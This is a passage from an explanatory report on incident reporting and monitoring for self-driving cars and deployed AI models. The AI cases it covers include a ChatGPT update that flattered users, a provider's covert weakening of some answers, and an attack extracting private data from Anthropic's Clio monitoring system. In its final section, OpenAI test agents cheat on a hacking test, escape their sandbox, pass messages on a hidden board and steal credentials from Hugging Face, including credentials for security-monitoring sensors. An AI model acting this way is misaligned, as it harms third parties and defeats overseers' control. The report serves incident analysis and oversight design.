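California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another agency that the car had then dragged a pedestrian, and it received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole video from the start. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Staff had planned to play the video without describing the dragging, and connection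 problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
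| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recall of all 950 cars to update the software |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 14, 2024 | US Attorney, Northern District of California | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

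Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The consent order had a term of two years, with an option for a third, and required Cruise to report its mileage, fleet size, major software updates and traffic violations. Under the standing order, NHTSA does not ask any other company for this information.

The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of GM. News outlets put Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Newsday reported that Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. California could impose the heaviest sanction because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate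 there.

The reporting duty worked indirectly here. Cruise's reports would have misled NHTSA, but the duty to file them made the omission an offence, and the car's recording proved the omission. Someone also had to ask for the recording. This crash was already notorious, but NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems alone and is unlikely to watch a video for each.

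### Who takes the blame

Nobody was in the Cruise car's driver's seat, so regulators dealt with the company. An earlier case, in which the car had a safety driver, went differently. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Uber employed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary, but Vasquez was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

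The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system drove, and had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors.

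Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, its employee, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator in such cases to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. An operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish draws examples from aviation and nuclear power, where investigators and the press have tended to blame the last person who touched the controls.

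Tempe fits this idea only in part. Vasquez had one main task, watching the road, and was not doing it. But people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber chose to give that job to a lone operator in a car with its emergency braking disabled. Blaming Vasquez was reasonable, but it left no one to answer for Uber's decisions in criminal court. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, except that here one person was held criminally responsible.

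NHTSA's order would now require a report of the Tempe crash within five days. The report would describe the car, the scene and the impact, but NHTSA would have to investigate to find out about staffing or disabled brakes. Even when a car has no safety driver, other people might be blamed for a crash. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that remote staff still help the cars when they run into trouble. The federal data do not distinguish between staff who drive a car remotely and staff who only advise it, though that difference could determine whether a remote worker was in control during a crash. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to start recording it.

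### Why crash counts need mileage

Cruise behaved badly after one crash, but that does not show whether its cars crashed more often than others. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers found 89 Waymo crashes and 50 Cruise crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 that seemed serious enough for a person to report to the police. Cruise had fewer, but a fair comparison requires dividing each count by the miles driven. The order does not require companies to publish their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or none.

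A safe fleet can look dangerous just because it drives more. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, so even at an unchanged crash rate, its crashes would have increased about 190-fold. Better recording also raises the count. A car maker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will report more Level 2 crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so a simple count makes the better-informed company look worse. Other AI incident data has the same problem, including the reports that newer AI incident laws require. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another, ten times as many reports may not mean it is less safe.

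Mileage also limits what anyone can conclude about rare events. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Applying the rule of three, with miles in place of trials, gives

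$n \approx \dfrac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and the calculation works only if nobody dies. Measuring the death rate, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, takes much longer. If the cars cause $k$ deaths, the estimated rate has a margin of error of roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release, and that regulators would have to accept some uncertainty.

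### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Although Waymo was not at fault, RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the simplest form of the test, which requires no deaths over that distance, no longer applies.

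Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo counts its crashes from its reports to NHTSA and calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human crash rates come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. By this method, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (about 180, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, compared with about 58).

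Waymo's own researchers, including Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and Trent Victor, developed these methods and wrote the main papers behind them. The papers passed peer review, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. Several of Waymo's choices still affect the results. For instance, people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

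Teoh and colleagues tested the claim another way. They reduced 1,692 federal records from several companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, had a human driving or were not really crashes. They judged from the narratives that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo cars operating without a driver accounted for 64 of these reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared the 64 with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements among human drivers in the same urban areas.

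| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result is strong, and the injury figure is very close to Waymo's. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists rest on too few crashes to support a conclusion, and the figures for deaths don't support one either. Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period. Human drivers in these areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have a one-in-three chance of having none over 50 million miles.

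The IIHS study was independent, but it used Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. It also relied on subjective judgments about police reports. It found a crash rate in San Francisco 35% below that of human drivers, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's current figure of 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes in different years, but the choice of comparison group probably also explains part of the difference. IIHS used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its comparison towards the denser and more dangerous streets where its cars operate.

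Empty cars also lower the injury rate because they have fewer people to hurt. Waymo's cars had no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Empty cars do not explain the lower rate of crashes of all kinds, and a person who avoids an injury benefits whatever the reason. But some of the empty miles may be extra traffic, and a rate per mile does not show the additional crashes this could cause.

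Reimer's more basic objection is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. RAND's calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A developer that applied it strictly would have to restart the count after each significant update and would never reach 275 million miles. In practice, researchers have to assume that a new version resembles the old one, and then check for a change.

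Researchers also disagree about whether average human drivers are the right comparison, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline but write that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies want to expand. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that Waymo's cars have crashed less than human drivers on city streets, largely because the company chose to publish its mileage. Nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for its competitors.

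### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash reports have led to repairs. Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, wrote that NHTSA had used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls, and the agency credits Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles for a software update (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, but nobody could verify this from the federal reports.

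Sixteen mostly minor crashes thus exposed a fault before it caused a serious injury. An early-warning system should do this, but this one finds faults only after a crash. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the federal order required no report. California's DMV still called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on November 11. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and the DMV said Waymo's corrections had not stopped them. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

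Waymo's crash statistics did not reveal this problem because they compare driving on surface streets and count only collisions. They omit a car that enters a closed lane among road workers unless it hits someone. NHTSA can still learn about such events from complaints and the press, and its order does not prevent it from investigating them. In July 2026 the agency's head described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was preparing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

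Such requirements could make entering a closed lane a violation in itself. Regulators would still need to be told when it happened, and in May NHTSA had rejected near-miss reporting because of the burden on companies. That burden is real, since cars constantly brake for hazards and regulators would learn nothing from most near misses. Requiring companies to report only when a car enters a closed road or obstructs an emergency vehicle would produce far fewer reports, and would have covered the incidents for which California removed Waymo's cars from its freeways.

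## Detecting faults in chat models already in public use

A decline in a chatbot's answers is harder to spot than a Waymo driving into a closed lane, which anyone working on the freeway could see. Each user sees only their own conversations and may take the fault for an ordinary mistake. The developer can draw on far more conversations but still has to notice that something has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a faulty chatbot in public use in 2025, and each later published a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner.

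### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

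OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write responses, scoring those responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

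OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The only warning came from some of its expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check that impression against, and it relied on the evaluations and A/B test instead.

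The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like a model that flatters them. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI has not said how many people used the flattering version of GPT-4o. The number was probably very large, because the update reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the flattering update prominently because it expected users to notice little difference.

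### Three bugs that degraded Claude

Anthropic took weeks to find the faults affecting Claude. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but at first staff could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three bugs in the systems that run its models. The details below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

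| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Reported reach | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 to 16 on most platforms, later on Amazon's |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Three models, no share given | September 2 |
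| Word selection | August 25 or 26 | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | One model confirmed, two more possible, no share given | September 4 to 12, with a later precautionary rollback |

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages were then likely to go to the same server. One person could therefore have a whole session spoiled while a colleague noticed nothing, which made the complaints contradictory. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately link them to the change.

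In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a problem related to the word-selection bug. When they removed it the following August, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause, they exposed the deeper bug it had been hiding. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. A made-up example shows how much noise matters. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of test questions but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall pass rate falls by 0.32 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

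$n \approx \dfrac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

questions before the change and as many after it. That comes to about 250,000. When 16% of requests go astray, the fall is 6.4 points and about 700 questions are enough. But the questions have to travel the same route as users' requests. A test on a separate, healthy server will find nothing however many questions it contains.

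User reports supplied much of the information that the evaluations lacked. Anthropic says that descriptions of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour helped its engineers isolate the bugs. On September 12 the company announced on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, promised to run them continuously on the live system, and added a test for unexpected characters.

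### How companies watch a live model

Automated classifiers do much of the routine monitoring. They are designed mainly to catch misuse, so a flattering answer or a stray Thai word might not trigger them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning conversations were. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. But the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison is only as reliable as the model's ratings, though these had matched human judgments well in a smaller check.

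A staged release limits the harm from faults that tests miss. The company gives a new version to a small "canary" group and watches for trouble before releasing it to everyone else. This works best for faults that appear at once. Anthropic already used staged releases in 2025, but a routing bug became serious only after a later, apparently harmless change sent more requests to the wrong servers.

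An A/B test compares the canary group with similar users who still have the old version, so a busy week or a news event affects both groups equally. Engineers can also compare kinds of server, which would suit a routing fault better than comparing users. Either comparison works only if engineers choose a measurement that the fault would change.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody chose to look for, because people complain about whatever bothers them. But the reports are slow and hard to interpret, and a company with millions of users always gets some complaints. Repeatedly asking the live system the same questions gives a steadier signal, because any change in the answers must come from the system or from chance.

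Anthropic's improvements did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in March and April 2026 to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until engineers fixed the bug on April 10.
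- On April 16, it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Again the company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. All three changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so tests run only through the API would not have detected the problems.

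Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but the March 4 change deliberately traded some intelligence for speed, which the company had explained to users in a message inside the product. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised to roll out changes more gradually, test each system prompt change more broadly, and have more staff use the same version as the public.

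### Looking for patterns without reading the chats

A company also needs to find problems that nobody has thought to test for or complained about. Reading users' conversations would help, but there are millions a day and many contain medical, financial or business secrets. In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a multi-stage system in which AI models do the reading.

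1. **Summarise.** A small model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. **Group.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sorts similar summaries into groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
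3. **Suppress small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, since a description of three people might identify them.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

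Analysts then browse the descriptions, which Clio arranges from broad topics to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. They tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right broad category. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

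Clio can expose behaviour that looks innocent in any single chat. In one case it grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to generate spam, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, when staff knew they could not predict every risk.

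The same design prevents Clio from detecting rare events. A single case of extreme misuse will not form a group, and if it did, the system would suppress the group for being too small. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended or what happened after the chat ended. It would probably have helped little with the bugs of August 2025, because a summary of what the user asked for looks the same whether the answer came from a working server or a broken one.

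Analysts can ask about the quality of the answers instead, but the results are less reliable. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that if they ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one every time. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because Claude stated it without hedging. Anthropic therefore advises against using the resulting groups of conversations to estimate how common a harm is. The accuracy figures from 2024 also do not apply to questions about quality, because they come from groupings by topic.

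Privacy makes it harder to find errors caused by badly worded questions. Anthropic acknowledges that such questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody in a research study can read the chats to check. The outside groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one question from the Oxford group's data because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

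### Who may read the conversations

Anthropic writes on a help page for users that its employees have no access to raw conversations through Clio. This is true of research, but Tamkin and colleagues describe different rules for safety investigations.

| | Research | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Removed | Kept |
| Final check for private information | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Possible |
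| Who sees the results | Analysts, as group descriptions | A small number of authorised staff |
| Reading of raw chats | No | Designated staff may read chats flagged for breaking the rules |

The difference is defensible, because Anthropic cannot ban a spammer it cannot identify. But a user who has read only the help page would not expect it. Clio works with summaries, while the original conversations stay on Anthropic's servers under its general retention policy and may later become evidence in a lawsuit. Clio excludes organisations that have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their data. Their conversations are better protected, but problems that affect only them are harder to find.

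Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed its search for the 2025 bugs. They limited how and when engineers could look at conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the problem. Anthropic kept the rules, said it would build better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy, and asked users to keep submitting examples. Relying on submissions lets users decide whether to share a conversation, but it misses faults they don't notice.

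The conflict doesn't arise for every fault, because some can be detected without reading the text. Counting the short requests that reached servers meant for long ones could have exposed the routing bug. Detecting flattery, however, requires a person or an automated system to read the model's responses.

Privacy is still at risk when a model reads the chats. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers by adding conversations to the sample. The targets were invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and were almost always right when they did. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

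Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this type of attack and listed protections it was exploring. It later gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the descriptions it planned to publish, and the laboratory could not. Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, since outsiders would have to plant chats without knowing the study's questions or dates, and those chats would then have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers who help design a study, or people they know, could have that information. Their experiment does not show that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets from Clio. The Imperial audit does not settle the matter either, because it tested what someone could learn from finished descriptions, not what they could do by planting conversations.

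*Urania* (2025) takes a more rigorous approach, a summary system with differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. In its basic form, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of results $S$,

$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$

where $M$ is the system and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who plants conversations. But if one person's chat can barely affect the results, the results cannot reveal a fault that only one person met.

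### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The faults of 2025 were accidents, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened some of a model's answers without telling the users who received them. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model and its tests. In a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. When Fable detected a request about hacking or biology, it openly handed it to an older model, but the limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would let Fable answer but make the answer worse, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

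Anthropic estimated that the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that it was dangerous for others to develop AI faster without comparable safeguards. Researchers found the passage about the limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

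On June 10, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the safeguard secret and apologised. It explained, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, which allowed a quicker release. That is a real advantage, but it meant customers received weakened answers they had no reason to distrust. A researcher comparing models on the affected tasks would have recorded a weakness without knowing that Anthropic had put it there.

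The restriction itself remains. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the apps now pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus, and tell the user. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also defended the limits on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

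The critics learned of the limits from Anthropic's document, not from Fable's answers. Testing would have been a poor way to find them. Someone who sent 1,000 requests representative of all traffic would have had about a one-in-four chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and a single weak answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

Outsiders also struggle with the simpler problem of checking which model they are using. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They trained classifiers to tell text written by four models from text written by compressed versions of the same models, which cost less to run, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is did not help either, because it can seldom identify its exact version and a provider can instruct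 it to give another name. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Some APIs return the probabilities a model assigned to possible next words, which can reveal small changes to the model even when its text looks the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to check 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it requires an API that returns these probabilities, and Anthropic's did not in the March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another inexpensive method that needs no access to the model's internals. Its developers tried it on 131 services. Both methods can detect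 that a service has changed, but not whether it got worse, and they would miss a safeguard that their test prompts never trigger.

Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure hardware that can certify to the customer which model produced an answer. For Fable 5, the certificate would also have had to cover the prompt and any adjustments made while the model ran, because Anthropic had planned to weaken the answers without switching models.

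## The Hugging Face break-in: alerts, logs and disclosure at OpenAI

An AI model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the restrictions on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither of the two models involved was deployed. According to OpenAI (2026), an internal prototype that it never intended to release carried out most of the break-in. The other model was a test copy of GPT-5.6 Sol without many of the safeguards on the version customers use.

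The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and looked for ways to cheat. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and had security alarms, logs and staff on call. Its later investigation showed how much of the agents' activity these safeguards had already detected.

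### What OpenAI noticed

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What people or alarms noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know what these messages meant |
| June 27 | A security alert, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
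| July 4–5 | An internal service failed, and staff found that an unauthorised user had administrator control of it | Repaired it as a security fault and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests that day |
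| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Made the link, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly on July 21 |

OpenAI's alarms failed during the break-in. The company's timeline contains no alert between July 8, when the agents regained internet access, and July 19. Detection had also been slow in May. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages on May 12, but staff didn't see any until about two weeks later.

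Better alarms would not have fixed the other failures, because somebody had already noticed the problem. In late May, one team did not pass on what it had seen to the people who would later need it. On June 27 the alarm worked, and responders found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, but judged that the test could continue. The mistake is understandable, since an agent probing a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent following its instructions.

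Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff fixed the flaw they had found, revoked credentials and informed the software's maker. The agents were looking for any way out, so these steps, though sensible for an ordinary security fault, did not stop them. They found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming.

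OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have".

Even after the successful alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

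### Why Hugging Face could not name the attacker

Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which staff analysed with AI in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the material because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

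The log showed what the attacker had done, and Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the system, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The system was in fact running models that their own developer was testing.

The break-in was hard to attribute. A server normally records the account and network address behind a request, but these agents used other people's accounts and worked through public web services, so many of the records pointed to innocent parties. Commands also don't show which model wrote them.

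Each company held part of the evidence, and they eventually made the link by comparing records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had traced to its own agents.

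Agent identifiers could shorten such a search. An organisation that runs agents would register with an issuing body and receive a secret signing key. Its systems would attach a signed label to every request an agent sends. The label would name the organisation, the model, the run and an emergency contact. The company receiving the request would check the signature with a matching public key and store the label in its log. Nobody could forge a label without the secret key. If Hugging Face had found such labels in its log, it could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack.

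The operator would have to attach the label at a point beyond the agent's control, such as the gateway that carries its traffic out of the company. Even then, an agent that found another way out would send requests without a label, and one working through somebody else's service might appear under that service's label. Hugging Face might therefore have received no OpenAI label. Deliberate attackers would not register their agents. Labels would be most useful when an agent causes harm through ordinary channels and its operator is willing to take responsibility. If most legitimate agents carried labels, companies could also treat unlabelled ones with more suspicion.

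Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for the internal service that agents misused, so staff could not tell from the credential alone which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the July outage. Separate credentials make it easier to trace an action to one run, and let staff cut off that run without stopping the others.

### Making changes to a log detectable

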